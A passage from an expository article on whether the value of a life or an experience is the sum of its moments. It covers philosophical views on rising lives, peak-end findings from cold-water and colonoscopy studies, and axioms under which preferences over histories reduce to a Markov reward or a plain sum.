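value of the event = contribution to the person's goals × value of those goals × degree to which the person deserves success

In Kauppinen's sense, people deserve success when they bring it about by using their abilities, regardless of moral merit. Suppose two writers both want fame, a goal worth 10, and both become famous. One does so by writing a novel, with a desert of 0.8, and the other by winning the lottery, with a desert of 0.1. If each event contributes fully to the goal, counted as 1, finishing the novel is worth 8 and winning the lottery is worth 1. Setbacks count negatively, and greater desert makes them worse. If a meteor hits a mathematician's house just before she solves a problem,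 it harms her story more the harder she has used her mind. Kauppinen gives no method for assigning such numbers and offers the formula as a guide for comparing lives.

On Kauppinen's account, an event can contribute to goals that the person adopts only later. This distinguishes the account from theories on which achieving a goal through one's own efforts makes a life better. Suppose a failed first marriage teaches someone how to make a second one work. On an achievement theory, the effort put into saving the first marriage adds no value to the person's life, because that goal still fails. On Kauppinen's account, the effort adds some value because it helps the second marriage.

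The table shows how the four explanations compare particular pairs of lives, or parts of lives, assuming that gains and losses count equally.

| Comparison | Later goods count more | Gains are good, losses bad | Achievement after effort | Connections between events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A weekend that ends well, instead of one that starts well | Better | Better | Equal | Equal |
| One good decade out of four, in third place instead of second, with no achievement or story | Better | Equal | Equal | Equal |
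| A mended marriage, instead of a happy second marriage | Equal | Equal | Better | Better |
| A failed marriage that helps the next one succeed, instead of one that was a dead loss | Equal | Equal | Equal | Better |

Because the explanations disagree, a preference for Velleman's rising life doesn't support any one of them over the others. The connection between events also doesn't explain every preference for improvement. Glasgow compares two years in which luck decides everything. One begins with unemployment and loneliness and ends with a good job and love, and the other runs in reverse. Kauppinen agrees that the improving year is better, but suggests that this is because we assume the person wanted work and love all along. This is hard to accept given his own formula, because a person hardly deserves success that comes by sheer luck, so the events should have little value as part of a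 story.

Elizabeth Harman put a more difficult case to Kauppinen. One gay man lives through a change from exclusion to acceptance, and another lives through the reverse. Neither helps cause the change. Kauppinen admits that the first life still seems preferable. He tentatively suggests that people who identify with a group may share in its successes and failures. That might be true, but it abandons the idea that a person's own goals and efforts make the difference. Glasgow's explanation is simpler in this case.

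### Hidden pleasures and pleasing stories

In *Pleasure and the Good Life* (2004), the philosopher Fred Feldman rejects all four explanations and argues that the value of a life is simply the sum of its pleasures and pains at every moment. According to Kauppinen, Feldman suggests that the rising life seems better because people unconsciously add pleasures that the example excludes. Someone whose life is improving can enjoy the improvement and look forward to more, while someone whose life is getting worse may miss what they have lost. If readers imagine these feelings, they are comparing lives with different sums.

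Velleman considers a related suspicion, that readers assume adult joys and miseries are more intense than childhood ones. He replies that people asked for their reasons would say that a life that improves is better than one that gets worse, without mentioning intensity. This is weak evidence, because people can be wrong about what shapes their judgements.

Dorsey tries to remove the extra feelings from his examples. He compares O. J. Simpson, who went from fame as a footballer and actor to a murder trial and later prison, with an invented woman who goes from prison to a celebrated career as a basketball coach. Dorsey stipulates that Simpson is unhappy only about being in jail, not about having once been better off, and that neither person ever wanted their life to have a particular slope. He still thinks the coach's life has something good that Simpson's lacks. Feldman could reply that readers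 still imagine the feelings even after Dorsey has told them not to.

Velleman's marriage example is particularly open to this reply. He describes one person who sees the ten bad years as a dead loss and another who sees them as the foundation of their happiness. It is hard to imagine the two looking back with equal contentment. If neither ever thought about the past, it would be less obvious that the mended marriage makes for a better life.

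Feldman also suggests that people may find a kind of beauty or appropriateness in a rising life, which would make it more pleasing to contemplate but no better for the person who lives it. Velleman insists that he doesn't mean a life that makes a better story to tell or hear. Kauppinen points out that a life of one success after another may make a dull story, yet the person is better off without failure and hardship. So people can distinguish a good story from a good life, at least when the two conflict. In a rising life the two coincide, so it is harder to know which one people are responding to. Psychologists have studied how people judge remembered experiences, but even proof that people prefer improvement would not show that improvement is good for them.

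### When a moment's value depends on other times

Another way to defend the sum is to accept that the rising life is better and count each moment's relational value as well as its internal value. A moment's internal value depends only on what is happening then, and its relational value comes from its connections with other times. Velleman gives moments only internal value and assigns the value of their connections to the life as a whole.

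Dorsey argues that we don't have to make this choice. As in his football trophy example, we can count the value of a connection as part of the value of the moment itself. In the marriage example, both lives came to 260, from ten years at 2 and thirty years at 8. If mending the marriage makes each bad year worth 3 instead of 2, that life comes to 270. Both methods can rank the lives the same way, so Dorsey thinks the shape of a life gives us no reason to accept or reject the sum.

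Brown objects that this defence lets later events affect how well off someone was earlier. He also objects that the puzzle began with two lives that had equal sums of momentary well-being. If the better life contains more of it, the sums were never equal, and Dorsey has either changed the example or given up the claim that shape matters when the sum stays the same.

Kauppinen similarly adds up the values of events but lets the value of each depend on what happens at other times, a view he calls externalist holism. An athlete's painful training is worth more if it leads to victory, and if it doesn't, it may count against the athlete's life. Kauppinen also cites the philosopher Jeff McMahan's argument that Velleman's position is unstable. Velleman allows later events to change the value of a period that is already over, so McMahan sees no reason why they should not change the value of a single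 moment.

The philosopher Ben Bradley objects that the intrinsic value of something should depend only on its intrinsic properties, and a moment's relation to a future championship isn't one of them. Kauppinen replies that the most basic facts about what is good for a person may involve relations between times.

Hersch and Weltman (2022), in *A new well-being atomism*, want to keep both the sum and Bradley's restriction. They adopt three commitments that the philosopher Jason Raibley uses to describe atomism: well-being at a moment is more basic than well-being over a life, well-being at a moment doesn't depend on anything that happens at other times, and the order of the moments doesn't affect the total.

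One account divides well-being at a moment into three parts to explain why an earned success seems better than a lucky one. The discrete part covers goods the person has at that moment, such as pleasure. The retrospective part covers the value the present has in light of the past, and the expectational part covers the value of what the person expects, or could expect, from the future. In the account's example, Val toils in obscurity from 1980 to 2004 and wins an Academy Award in 2005. The award doesn't make the early years better, but it is worth more in 2005 because Val toiled for it, even if Val doesn't think about the past.

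Hersch and Weltman deny that this makes the value of 2005 depend on earlier years. They argue that it depends on Val having won the award and having toiled, which are both facts that hold in 2005. But suppose another actor wins the same award after an easy career and falsely remembers 25 years of struggle. If the award is worth more to Val, then its value does depend on the past, even if we call Val's toil a present fact. If it is worth the same to both, then an earned success is worth no more than a lucky one. Hersch and Weltman seem drawn to both answers. They appeal to what really happened in the person's past, but they also treat past events as just a way to make a present comparison possible, and say that anything else that allowed the comparison would serve as well.

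Hersch and Weltman hold that an athlete's training has value to the extent that the athlete can expect it to help, whether or not victory follows. They compare this to an investment, which we price by what we expect it to earn. They accept the same result in Dorsey's case of Albert, a physicist who dies before finishing his life's work. If his students are well placed to complete it, Albert could reasonably expect them to do so, and this was good for him while he lived. His life is no worse if a freak accident later ruins the project. They admit that this goes against some people's intuitions. In effect, they let a moment's value depend on the past (though they deny this) but not on what actually happens in the future.

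### What the sum still rules out

If a life's value is the sum of the values of its moments, and each moment's value depends only on what happens within it, then rearranging the same moments cannot change the life's value. Mending a marriage would also make the life no better or worse than starting a new one that is just as happy.

If relational value is unlimited, the claim is compatible with any ranking of lives. Even if a year's value can depend only on the past, we can give the last year of each life whatever value brings its total to what the ranking requires, as with the four kinds of second year in the craft example. Velleman similarly points out that if we define the value of the second egg roll as whatever it adds to the first, the two values are certain to add up.

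A sum becomes restrictive again if we limit how much the value of a moment can vary. The philosopher Owen King objects that adding up moments makes a long enough life that is barely worth living better than a short, excellent one. Hersch and Weltman suggest giving the excellent moments much higher numbers, but this only delays the problem. If an excellent year is worth 1 million and a barely good one is worth 1, then fifty excellent years are worth 50 million, and the barely good life is worth more after 50 million years. To prevent this, the barely good years must become worth less as they go on, or be worth nothing. Hersch and Weltman leave room for theories of well-being on which this is true, but the value of a year then depends on how many came before it.

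It also matters whether later events can change the value of earlier ones. In an ordinary sum, value already collected cannot affect which choice is best, but in Kauppinen's sum it can. Kauppinen discusses Don, who has been married to Betty for twenty years of many struggles and could leave her for someone else. Suppose the rest of his life would be worth 20 with Betty and 24 with the new partner, but staying would make the past twenty years worth 10, and leaving would make them worth 2. His whole life is worth 30 if he stays and 26 if he leaves, although leaving gives him the better future.

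Bradley sees nothing imprudent in choosing the best available future. But if Don did so, his choice would depend on when he made it. On his wedding day, when all forty years lie ahead, he would choose the life with Betty. Twenty years later he would choose to leave, even if he had known from the start how everything would turn out. Bradley thinks this makes no sense. Kauppinen replies that people may, to some extent, decide how to weigh their future against their whole life. Kauppinen accepts that if Don cares mainly about the future, his interests change as time passes. On his wedding day it would then be prudent for Don to make sure he never meets the other woman.

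On Hersch and Weltman's account, the choice that gives Don the best future always gives him the best whole life too, because his past years keep the value they had and any benefit from mending the marriage belongs to the years that follow. Those later years can still be worth more because of what came before them, so Don has to know his past to work out which future is best.

Even if the order of moments doesn't matter, it takes a further argument to show that their values add up. Velleman thinks that a cow's don't. He assumes that a cow cannot think of itself as existing over time, and so cannot care about one sequence of moments more than another. It can be well or badly off at each moment, but he thinks that these values have no total, not even zero. Kauppinen, by contrast, compares two possible lives for a dog by adding up the satisfactions in each, and thinks that the order of the satisfactions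 makes no difference.

In *The Passing of Temporal Well-Being* (2018), Ben Bramble denies that well-being at a moment exists, for people or anyone else. If he is right, there are no momentary values to sum. According to Hersch and Weltman, he also argues that many additional pleasant moments might add little or nothing to how fortunate a life is, depending on the pleasures. A defender of summing could count the thousandth identical pleasure as zero. That would give the total Bramble wants, but the zero would not measure how well off the person is at that moment, because the pleasure may feel just as good as the first.

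## Do people judge sequences of experiences by adding them up?

Psychologists have tested this mostly on short episodes of pain or pleasure. People report how they feel from moment to moment, and afterwards judge the whole episode or choose which of two episodes to repeat. If they judged by adding up the moments, extra pain would always make an episode worse and extra pleasure would always make it better. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) call this principle temporal monotonicity and treat it like a rule of logic that judgments should follow.

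### The cold-water study

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, had 32 male students put a hand in painfully cold water twice. In the short trial, one hand spent 60 seconds in water at 14°C. In the long trial, the other hand did the same, then stayed in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to about 15°C. Most students found those extra 30 seconds less painful but still unpleasant. Half the students did the short trial first. All of them expected a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat.

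Of the 32 students, 22 chose the long trial, even though it contained all the pain of the short one plus more. Anyone trying to minimise total pain would have chosen the short one. In a second group, who didn't have to rate their pain during the trials, 24 of 37 chose the long one. The milder ending seems to explain this preference. In the first group, 17 of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points on a scale from 0 to 14 chose the long trial, compared with 5 of the 11 who felt little or no improvement.

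Seventeen of the 32 students said correctly that the long trial was longer, nine noticed no difference and six thought it was shorter. These beliefs were only weakly related to their choices, with a correlation of 0.16, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. Their judgements of which trial had been more uncomfortable overall correlated with their choices at 0.80. One student, after comparing the durations, muttered that "the choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense".

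### The peak-end rule

Kahneman and his co-authors explain such choices by the peak-end rule, under which people judge an episode by averaging how it felt at its most intense moment and at its last moment. In an earlier experiment by Carol Varey and Kahneman, participants read ratings of another person's discomfort, given every five minutes on a scale from 0 to 10. The table compares two of these episodes.

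| Discomfort ratings | Sum | Peak-end score | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 8 | 15 | (8 + 8) / 2 = 8 | 5 |
| 2, 5, 8, 4 | 19 | (8 + 4) / 2 = 6 | 4.75 |

The last five minutes raise the sum of the discomfort but lower the peak-end score, and participants judged the longer episode much less unpleasant. Across all the episodes in the experiment, the peak and the end together accounted for 94% of the variation in people's judgements. Duration explained only another 3%, an effect psychologists call duration neglect.

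The mean rating is also lower for the longer episode, so someone who averaged all the ratings would make the same judgement. This pair alone therefore doesn't show that people attend to the peak and the end. Both rules ignore duration, because listing every rating twice would double the sum but leave the mean and the peak-end score unchanged.

Fredrickson and Kahneman looked for the same pattern in people's own experiences. They showed participants sixteen short films without a plot. Half were pleasant, such as views of a coral reef, and half were unpleasant, such as an amputation. Each film had two versions, lasting about 45 seconds and about two minutes. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) reports that the peak-end average of the moment-by-moment ratings correlated with the overall ratings at 0.77 for pleasant films and 0.69 for unpleasant ones. Once the researchers took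 this average into account, duration had almost no correlation with the overall ratings.

### Colonoscopies with a milder ending

Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996), in *Patients' memories of painful medical treatments*, studied 154 patients having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube. Patients reported their pain every minute and later rated the total amount of pain. The procedures lasted between 4 and 69 minutes, but these ratings had a correlation of only 0.03 with duration, compared with 0.67 with the peak-end average. The doctors' views on whether a patient should have had more anaesthetic were also almost unrelated to how long the procedure had lasted.

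Procedures that end gently may differ from others in many ways, so these correlations don't prove that a gentle ending improves the memory. *Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) tested this in a randomised trial with 682 patients. For about half, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. This was uncomfortable, but less painful than what came before. Patients did not know which group they were in.

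| | Usual procedure | Extended procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Pain in the last three minutes (0–10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Average pain (0–10) | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Duration in minutes | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Remembered total discomfort (0–10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

The milder ending improved patients' memories by about a tenth. Its effect on behaviour is less certain, because the difference in return rates could easily be due to chance. That difference became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for patients' medical history, the reason for the examination and its findings.

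The trial is also weaker evidence against adding than the cold-water study. Multiplying average pain by duration gives a total of about 99 for the usual procedure and 97 for the extended one. The extra minutes must have added some discomfort for each patient who had them, but by these figures the group that remembered the procedure more favorably did not suffer more in total. The trial does show that changing the end of an episode can change how people remember it.

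### How large are the effects?

*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 results from studies of this kind. The peak-end average correlated with people's overall judgements at 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.66). The trend (whether an experience got better or worse) and the first moment had weaker effects, and the effect of duration was close to zero.

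The mean of all the moments, however, predicted judgements about as well as the peak and the end did. In the colonoscopy trial, average pain correlated with remembered discomfort at 0.56, compared with 0.44 for peak pain and 0.33 for final pain. An episode with a bad peak or a bad end usually has a bad average too, so a high correlation for the peak-end score doesn't mean that people ignore everything else.

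To separate the two, researchers have to test whether peaks and ends still matter among people with the same average. Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025) did this in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, in which 1,889 people in Germany and Poland reported their happiness several times a day for four weeks. Afterwards, all of them rated the statement "In general, I feel happy", and some also estimated their average response over the four weeks. The table gives the weight of each predictor, on a common scale, when all three are used together to predict these answers.

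| Question asked afterwards | Mean of all reports | Happiest moment | Last moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness in general | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Average response over four weeks | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

People asked to estimate their average happiness gave no detectable extra weight to their happiest or last moment, though their happiest week had some influence. The general question produced small peak and end effects. These effects aren't clearly mistakes, because the question isn't specifically about those four weeks, and someone's latest mood may be relevant to how happy they are in general.

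In ordinary life, then, the mean of the moments predicts people's judgements much better than the peak or the end does. This isn't evidence that people add up the moments. A sum is the mean multiplied by the duration, and everyone in this study reported on the same four weeks, so the sum and the mean made the same predictions. Most experiments in which durations differ find that people ignore duration.

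Even duration neglect has exceptions. Li and Lapate (2022) used sequences that mixed different emotions and found that duration mattered as well as peaks and endings. Kahneman and colleagues had themselves predicted that people would notice an episode's duration when it was much longer or shorter than expected. In *Questioning the End Effect*, Tully and Meyvis (2016) reproduced the usual findings about endings but attributed them to other processes, arguing that a moment doesn't get extra weight simply for coming last.

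### Planned sequences and whole lives

Memory plays a smaller part when people choose between future plans. In *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes* (1993), the economists George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked students about free dinners at a fancy French restaurant and a local Greek one. Among those who preferred French food, 80% wanted a French dinner in one month rather than in two. But when the plan included both restaurants, 57% wanted the Greek dinner first and the French one a month later. So at least 37% of this group gave both answers.

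If each dinner is equally enjoyable in either month, no pair of weights for the two months explains both answers. Wanting the single French dinner sooner requires more weight on the first month, but wanting to finish with the better dinner requires more weight on the second. A more flexible sum could fit both answers, but only if the gap in enjoyment between Greek and French food changed from one month to the next. A simpler explanation is that people care about improvement once they think of the dinners as a sequence.

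Loewenstein and Prelec also found that people like to spread good outcomes over time. This preference is harder to represent with a sum, for the same reason as the wish to vary steak and chicken. Whether someone wants a special dinner this weekend depends on whether they are having one next weekend.

In *End Effects of Rated Life Quality*, Diener, Wirtz and Oishi (2001) asked people to rate descriptions of whole lives. People rated a wonderful life that ended abruptly above the same life with some mildly pleasant years added, which the researchers named the James Dean effect. They also rated a terrible life as more desirable if it had extra years that were only moderately bad (the Alexander Solzhenitsyn effect). Summing yearly pleasures and pains would give the opposite ranking in both cases.

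Diener and his colleagues conclude that people weight the end of a life heavily, but averaging would produce the same two effects. If we add five years at level 6 to a wonderful life of thirty years at level 9, the sum rises from 270 to 300, while the mean falls from 9 to about 8.6. If we add five years at −4 to thirty years at −9, the sum falls from −270 to −290, but the mean rises to about −8.3. Putting the milder years in the middle would distinguish the two explanations, because the mean would change just as much while the peak and the end stayed the same.

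### When the right total is an integral

To call any of these judgements mistaken, we need a standard for what an episode is really worth. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin worked one out for pleasure and pain. They use the name instant utility for how good or bad a moment feels, with zero for a moment that is neither. An episode then has a profile, which gives the instant utility at each point in time. Their question was how the total utility of an episode should depend on its profile. They proposed three conditions:

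- Adding a neutral period to a profile doesn't change its total utility.
- Raising instant utility at any time never lowers total utility.
- If one part of a longer profile is replaced by a part with higher total utility, the total utility of the whole goes up.

Given a complete ranking of profiles and a technical assumption of continuity, these conditions hold exactly when total utility ranks profiles by

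∫ v(u(t)) dt,

where u(t) is the instant utility at time t and v is a function that never decreases and gives zero the value zero. An integral is the continuous version of a sum. If time comes in equal steps, this is a return without discounting, with v(u) as the reward for each step.

The proof divides the whole period into at least three equal intervals and uses Gorman's theorem on separable preferences. The third condition makes the ranking of beginnings independent of what follows, and the ranking of endings independent of what came before. Gorman's theorem extends this independence to every group of intervals, so the value of a profile is a sum of one function for each interval. These functions must all be the same because of the condition on neutral periods, under which an hour at level 5 is worth the same alone, followed by two neutral hours, or between two neutral hours. Making the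 intervals shorter and shorter turns the sum into the integral.

The function v allows for ratings that give only the order of feelings, so that a pain rated 8 may be more than twice as bad as one rated 4. To do without v, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin replace the third condition with a stronger one: if two profiles both improve by the same number of points for the same length of time, their ranking doesn't change. Total utility then ranks profiles by the plain integral of the ratings.

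The peak-end rule violates even the condition on neutral periods. Adding a 0 to the end of the pain ratings 2, 5, 8 lowers the peak-end score from 8 to 4, though nothing pleasant has happened. Temporal monotonicity follows from the first two conditions alone, because adding a neutral period changes nothing and making that period painful cannot improve the total. The preference for the long cold-water trial therefore conflicts with at least one of these two conditions, not just with the choice of an integral as the standard.

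Whether ratings can be added up depends on what they include. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin accept that the value of an event can depend on other events. For example, whether a long walk is better than an afternoon with a book depends on whether someone spent the morning playing tennis or sitting at a computer. They assume that the afternoon's rating already reflects this, along with any other effect of earlier or expected events. They also assume that a rating of 5 means the same throughout an episode and in every episode being compared.

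The order of events can therefore affect the integral, even though rearranging the same ratings does not. Suppose lukewarm water feels pleasant after cold water, at +2, but disappointing after a hot bath, at −1. Changing the order of the baths changes the ratings and so may change the integral. This is the same redescription that made a sum work for the two crafts.

*Back to Kahneman* (2024) argues that few episodes may meet these requirements. The ratings must capture every relevant aspect of how a moment feels, and the episode must be independent of any others that might be combined with it. In *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility* (2023), Mitrouchev sees philosophical problems with separability and with the assumption that timing makes no difference, and considers basing the theory on remembered utility instead.

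A rating can reflect how the past affects someone's feelings now, but not how later events will change the meaning of the present. If mending a marriage makes its bad years more valuable, as some of the philosophers discussed earlier believe, no rating from those years could show it. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin don't claim otherwise, since they apply their theory only where someone has already judged that pleasure and pain are what matter.

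### Mistakes or preferences?

Kahneman and his co-authors think it was a mistake to choose the long cold-water trial. They doubt that any student offered a towel after 60 seconds would have preferred to keep his hand in the water. The choice alone doesn't prove it was a mistake, because someone who valued a gentle ending would make the same choice.

Better evidence comes from unpublished experiments that Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin describe. When people saw the profiles of a long and a short trial together, they almost always chose the short one. When they judged profiles one at a time, most followed the peak-end rule. If people had a considered preference for gentle endings, they ought to have kept it when they compared the trials directly, and most didn't. The pain in these experiments was hypothetical, but the participants could see all the information that the cold-water students had to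 remember.

Memory errors do not fully explain these judgements, because people can neglect a profile's duration even while reading its numbers. Memory can also distort the judgements, however. Poirier, Kusev and colleagues (2015), in *Retrospective evaluations of sequences*, found that people's ratings of how pleasant a list of words was depended on where a negative word appeared and how easily they could remember it.

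The colonoscopy patients rated their total pain or discomfort, so a rating that ignores duration is inaccurate, whatever the patient values. But the longer procedure may not have been worse for them, because a bad memory can itself be unpleasant. If the extra minutes add 3 units of pain but spare the patient 1 unit of distress on each of five later occasions, the longer procedure has the lower total once we count those occasions. Whether a preference conflicts with adding can therefore depend on when we say the episode ends. The cold-water choices probably still conflict with adding, since nothing the students said suggested that they benefited from the extra pain.

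The restaurant plans fit the structural reading better. The students compared complete plans for the future, so they had no past episode to misremember. But Feldman's reply about rising lives applies here too. If the students expected to enjoy looking forward to the French dinner, the plan that ended with it could have the higher sum. To rule this out, researchers could ask people to choose for someone who will learn of each dinner only on the day. If people still preferred the improving order, anticipation would be a hard way to explain it.

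People judging described lives don't have to remember their own pain either, but they may still average when they mean to judge a total. If they rate each life separately, they may overlook duration, as they do with profiles of pain. Asking them to compare the lives directly would again be more informative, especially if they were told that the longer life contains everything good in the shorter one.

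Events after a person's death provide another test, because they add no moments to the life. *Posthumous events affect rated quality and happiness of lives* reports that reversals of fortune after death shifted people's ratings of how good a life had been in the direction of the later event. The effect was unrelated to how engaging a story the life made. People may sincerely believe that success after death can make a life better, for instance if they care about whether a project succeeds. But the same events also changed ratings of how happy the life had been. If happiness means how the person felt, events after death cannot change it, so at least part of the effect looks like a mistake.

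## Which preferences over histories can a step reward represent?

Psychologists have found that people's choices often break the standard rules of rational preference. Bowling and colleagues don't regard this as an objection to the reward hypothesis, because what people do is a separate question from which goals someone could state consistently. They assume consistent preferences and ask what else must be true for a Markov reward to represent them.

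In their account, histories are finite, and each step consists of an observation and the action that follows it. A goal is a ranking of gambles, meaning probability distributions over histories. For instance, two years at craft A might rank above an even chance of AB or BA. The ranking has to cover gambles because a policy rarely leads to just one history.

### Four axioms about gambles

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern found four conditions, or axioms, under which someone ranks gambles by an expected value. Bowling and colleagues illustrate them with an apple, a banana and some chocolate:

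- Completeness: of any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good. Someone can be indifferent between the apple and the banana, but cannot decline to compare them.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers the apple to the banana and the banana to the chocolate also prefers the apple to the chocolate.
- Independence: someone who prefers the apple to the banana also prefers a coin toss between the apple and the chocolate to one between the banana and the chocolate.
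- Continuity: if the banana ranks between the other two, some gamble between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.

Preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when some utility function u gives each history a number so that the better gamble is always the one with the higher average u. Only the zero and the unit of u are arbitrary, as with a temperature scale. If the apple has utility 1, the chocolate has utility 0, and the banana is as good as a 70% chance of the apple and a 30% chance of the chocolate, then the banana has utility 0.7.

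Some goals, such as maximising one quantity while keeping the average of another above a limit, can violate both independence and continuity. But ranking gambles on the two crafts by the average of the 10s and 4s satisfies all four axioms, so caring about structure is consistent with them.

The axioms guarantee a value for each history, not for each step. We could define a step's reward as how much it raises the value of the history so far, but that reward would depend on everything that had happened. Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom to get a Markov reward.

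### Temporal gamma-indifference

Write t·A for step t followed by A, where A is a history or a gamble between histories. The fifth axiom, temporal gamma-indifference, requires each step t to have a discount γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for every A and B,

w(t·A) + (1 − w)B ∼ w(t·B) + (1 − w)A, where w = 1 / (1 + γ(t)).

The left side is a gamble that gives t·A with probability w and B otherwise, and ∼ means "is as good as".

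The axiom is easiest to understand when γ(t) is 1, so that w is one half. Suppose t is a visit to the dentist, A is a holiday and B is a week at work. One coin toss gives either the dentist and then the holiday, or just the work. The other gives either the dentist and then the work, or just the holiday. Both tosses give an even chance of each of the three, so they differ only in what follows the dentist. The axiom requires the person to be indifferent between the two tosses, so someone who finds a holiday especially welcome after the dentist would violate it.

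A smaller γ(t) changes the odds. With γ(t) = 0.5, for example, w is two thirds.

The recursion follows in a few lines. Equally good gambles have the same average utility, so

w u(t·A) + (1 − w)u(B) = w u(t·B) + (1 − w)u(A).

Dividing by w gives

u(t·A) + γ(t)u(B) = u(t·B) + γ(t)u(A).

Now let B be the empty history, in which nothing happens, and set its utility to 0. Then t·B is just the step t, and we can call its utility r(t). Writing h for A, we get

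u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

Bowling and colleagues call this result the Markov reward theorem. Conversely, if a reward function and a discount function of this kind represent someone's preferences, those preferences satisfy all five axioms. Applying the recursion repeatedly gives the value of a longer history. If three steps have rewards of 2, 4 and 10, and the first two have discounts of 0.5 and 0.8, the history is worth 2 + (0.5 × 4) + (0.5 × 0.8 × 10) = 8.

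The recursion also determines how a first step can affect the comparison between two continuations:

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)].

In words, the first step can rescale the difference between the continuations but cannot reverse it. If A is 8 better than B on its own, it is 4 better after a step with a discount of 0.5. After a step with a discount of 0, all continuations are equally good, as at the end of a game.

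The discount may differ between steps, so this form can represent some interactions between steps that a plain sum cannot. Suppose a person either trains for a year or doesn't, and then gets a good job worth 8 or a poor one worth 2. Training has a reward of 0 and a discount of 1, and not training has a reward of 1 and a discount of 0.5.

| | Good job | Poor job |
|---|---|---|
| Training first | 8 | 2 |
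| No training | 5 | 2 |

The good job is worth 6 more than the poor one after training, and only 3 more without it. The recursion can represent these values, but they fail Fishburn's test for a sum. An even chance of the top-left or bottom-right outcome averages 5, while an even chance of the other two averages 3.5, although each option in each year has the same odds in both gambles.

### The two crafts and the bonus for improvement

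The craft example, where staying is worth 10 and switching 4, goes beyond rescaling. Let d be the difference in value between the one-year histories A and B, so that d = u(A) − u(B). After a first year at A, continuing with A is worth 6 more than moving to B. After a first year at B, a second year at A is worth 6 less than another year at B. The recursion therefore requires

6 = γ(A)d and −6 = γ(B)d.

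If d is positive, γ(B) has to be negative. If d is negative, γ(A) has to be negative, and if d is zero, neither equation can hold. So no Markov reward with non-negative discounts represents these preferences, even if the discount varies from step to step. The wish to vary steak and chicken leads to the same contradiction.

The earlier preference for improvement, which adds a bonus of 1 if the second year is better than the first, fails less obviously. After a first year at level 4, a second year at 2, 4 or 4.5 contributes 2, 4 or 5.5. After a first year at 4.5, it contributes 2, 4 or 4.5. The order is the same in both cases, so there seems to be no reversal.

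When the options include gambles, the first year can change how the person ranks options for the second. For example, the second year could be either a certain 4 or a gamble with a 70% chance of 4.5 and a 30% chance of 2. After a first year at 4, the gamble is worth 4.45 on average, which is better than the certain 4. After a first year at 4.5, it is worth only 3.75, which is worse. However the person ranks these two options on their own, at least one of the first years changes the ranking, so the fifth axiom excludes the bonus too.

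### From an affine recursion to a plain sum

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, derived a very similar recursion from a condition that is easier to state. Preferences are memoryless if someone can ignore a shared past when comparing two gambles on the future:

τ·L ≽ τ·M exactly when L ≽ M,

where τ is any trajectory and L and M are gambles that start in the state where τ ends.

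The proof uses the fact that two utility functions for the same preferences can differ only in their zero and their unit. Memorylessness means that putting step t in front of every continuation doesn't change their ranking. So u(t·L) and u(L), as functions of the continuation L, represent the same preferences, and u(t·L) = r(t) + m(t)u(L) for some number r(t) and some positive number m(t). A rule like this, which multiplies by one constant and adds another, is called affine.

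This argument depends on gambles. Koopmans's stationarity also requires preferences to stay the same when the same outcome is added before each option, but it doesn't produce a sum, because a ranking of guaranteed outcomes doesn't determine the size of the differences between them.

Memorylessness is equivalent to Bowling and colleagues' fifth axiom if all discounts are positive. They state the equivalence for any non-negative discounts, but their proof assumes positive ones, and the equivalence fails when a discount is zero. A zero discount makes all continuations after that step equally good, whereas memorylessness requires a better continuation to remain better.

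A plain sum needs a stronger condition, which Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call additivity. For any two trajectories τ₁ and τ₂ that end in the same state, and any other gambles N and K,

p(τ₁·L) + (1 − p)N ≽ p(τ₁·M) + (1 − p)K

has to hold exactly when it holds with τ₂ in place of τ₁. Here N and K work like weights on a scale. By varying them, we can measure how much better L is than M, and additivity requires the answer to be the same after either past. The first step can then no longer rescale anything.

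To see why, take a step t and a continuation τ with nonzero value u(τ). Additivity implies that a fair coin toss between "t, then τ" and an empty trajectory is as good as one between t alone and τ alone. Equating the averages gives r(t) + m(t)u(τ) = r(t) + u(τ), so m(t) = 1.

The two conditions can lead to opposite choices. Suppose a journey can start by ferry, with a reward of 3, or by bus, with a reward of 1, and can end with a hike worth 10 or a museum worth 8. Under a plain sum, the ferry and the hike (13) must be better than the bus and the museum (9). But if the ferry is exhausting enough to cut the value of whatever follows to a tenth, while the bus leaves it unchanged, the ferry and the hike are worth only 4 (3 + 0.1 × 10), and the bus and the museum are still worth 9. Memorylessness allows this, because the hike is still better than the museum after either start.

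A still stronger condition, path-obliviousness, applies when only the final state matters, not how the agent got there. The value of a trajectory is then φ(final state) − φ(first state), where φ assigns each state a number called its potential. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest that chess, tennis and freestyle swimming fit this condition but gymnastics, figure skating and diving do not.

| Condition added to the four axioms | Value of step t followed by h | Effect of t on the difference between two continuations |
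|---|---|---|
| Memorylessness | r(t) + m(t)u(h) | Multiplies it by a positive number |
| Temporal gamma-indifference | r(t) + γ(t)u(h) | Multiplies it by a number from 0 to 1 |
| Temporal gamma-indifference with a constant discount | r(t) + γu(h) | Multiplies it by γ, whatever t is |
| Additivity | r(t) + u(h) | None |
| Path-obliviousness | φ(final state) − φ(first state) | None |

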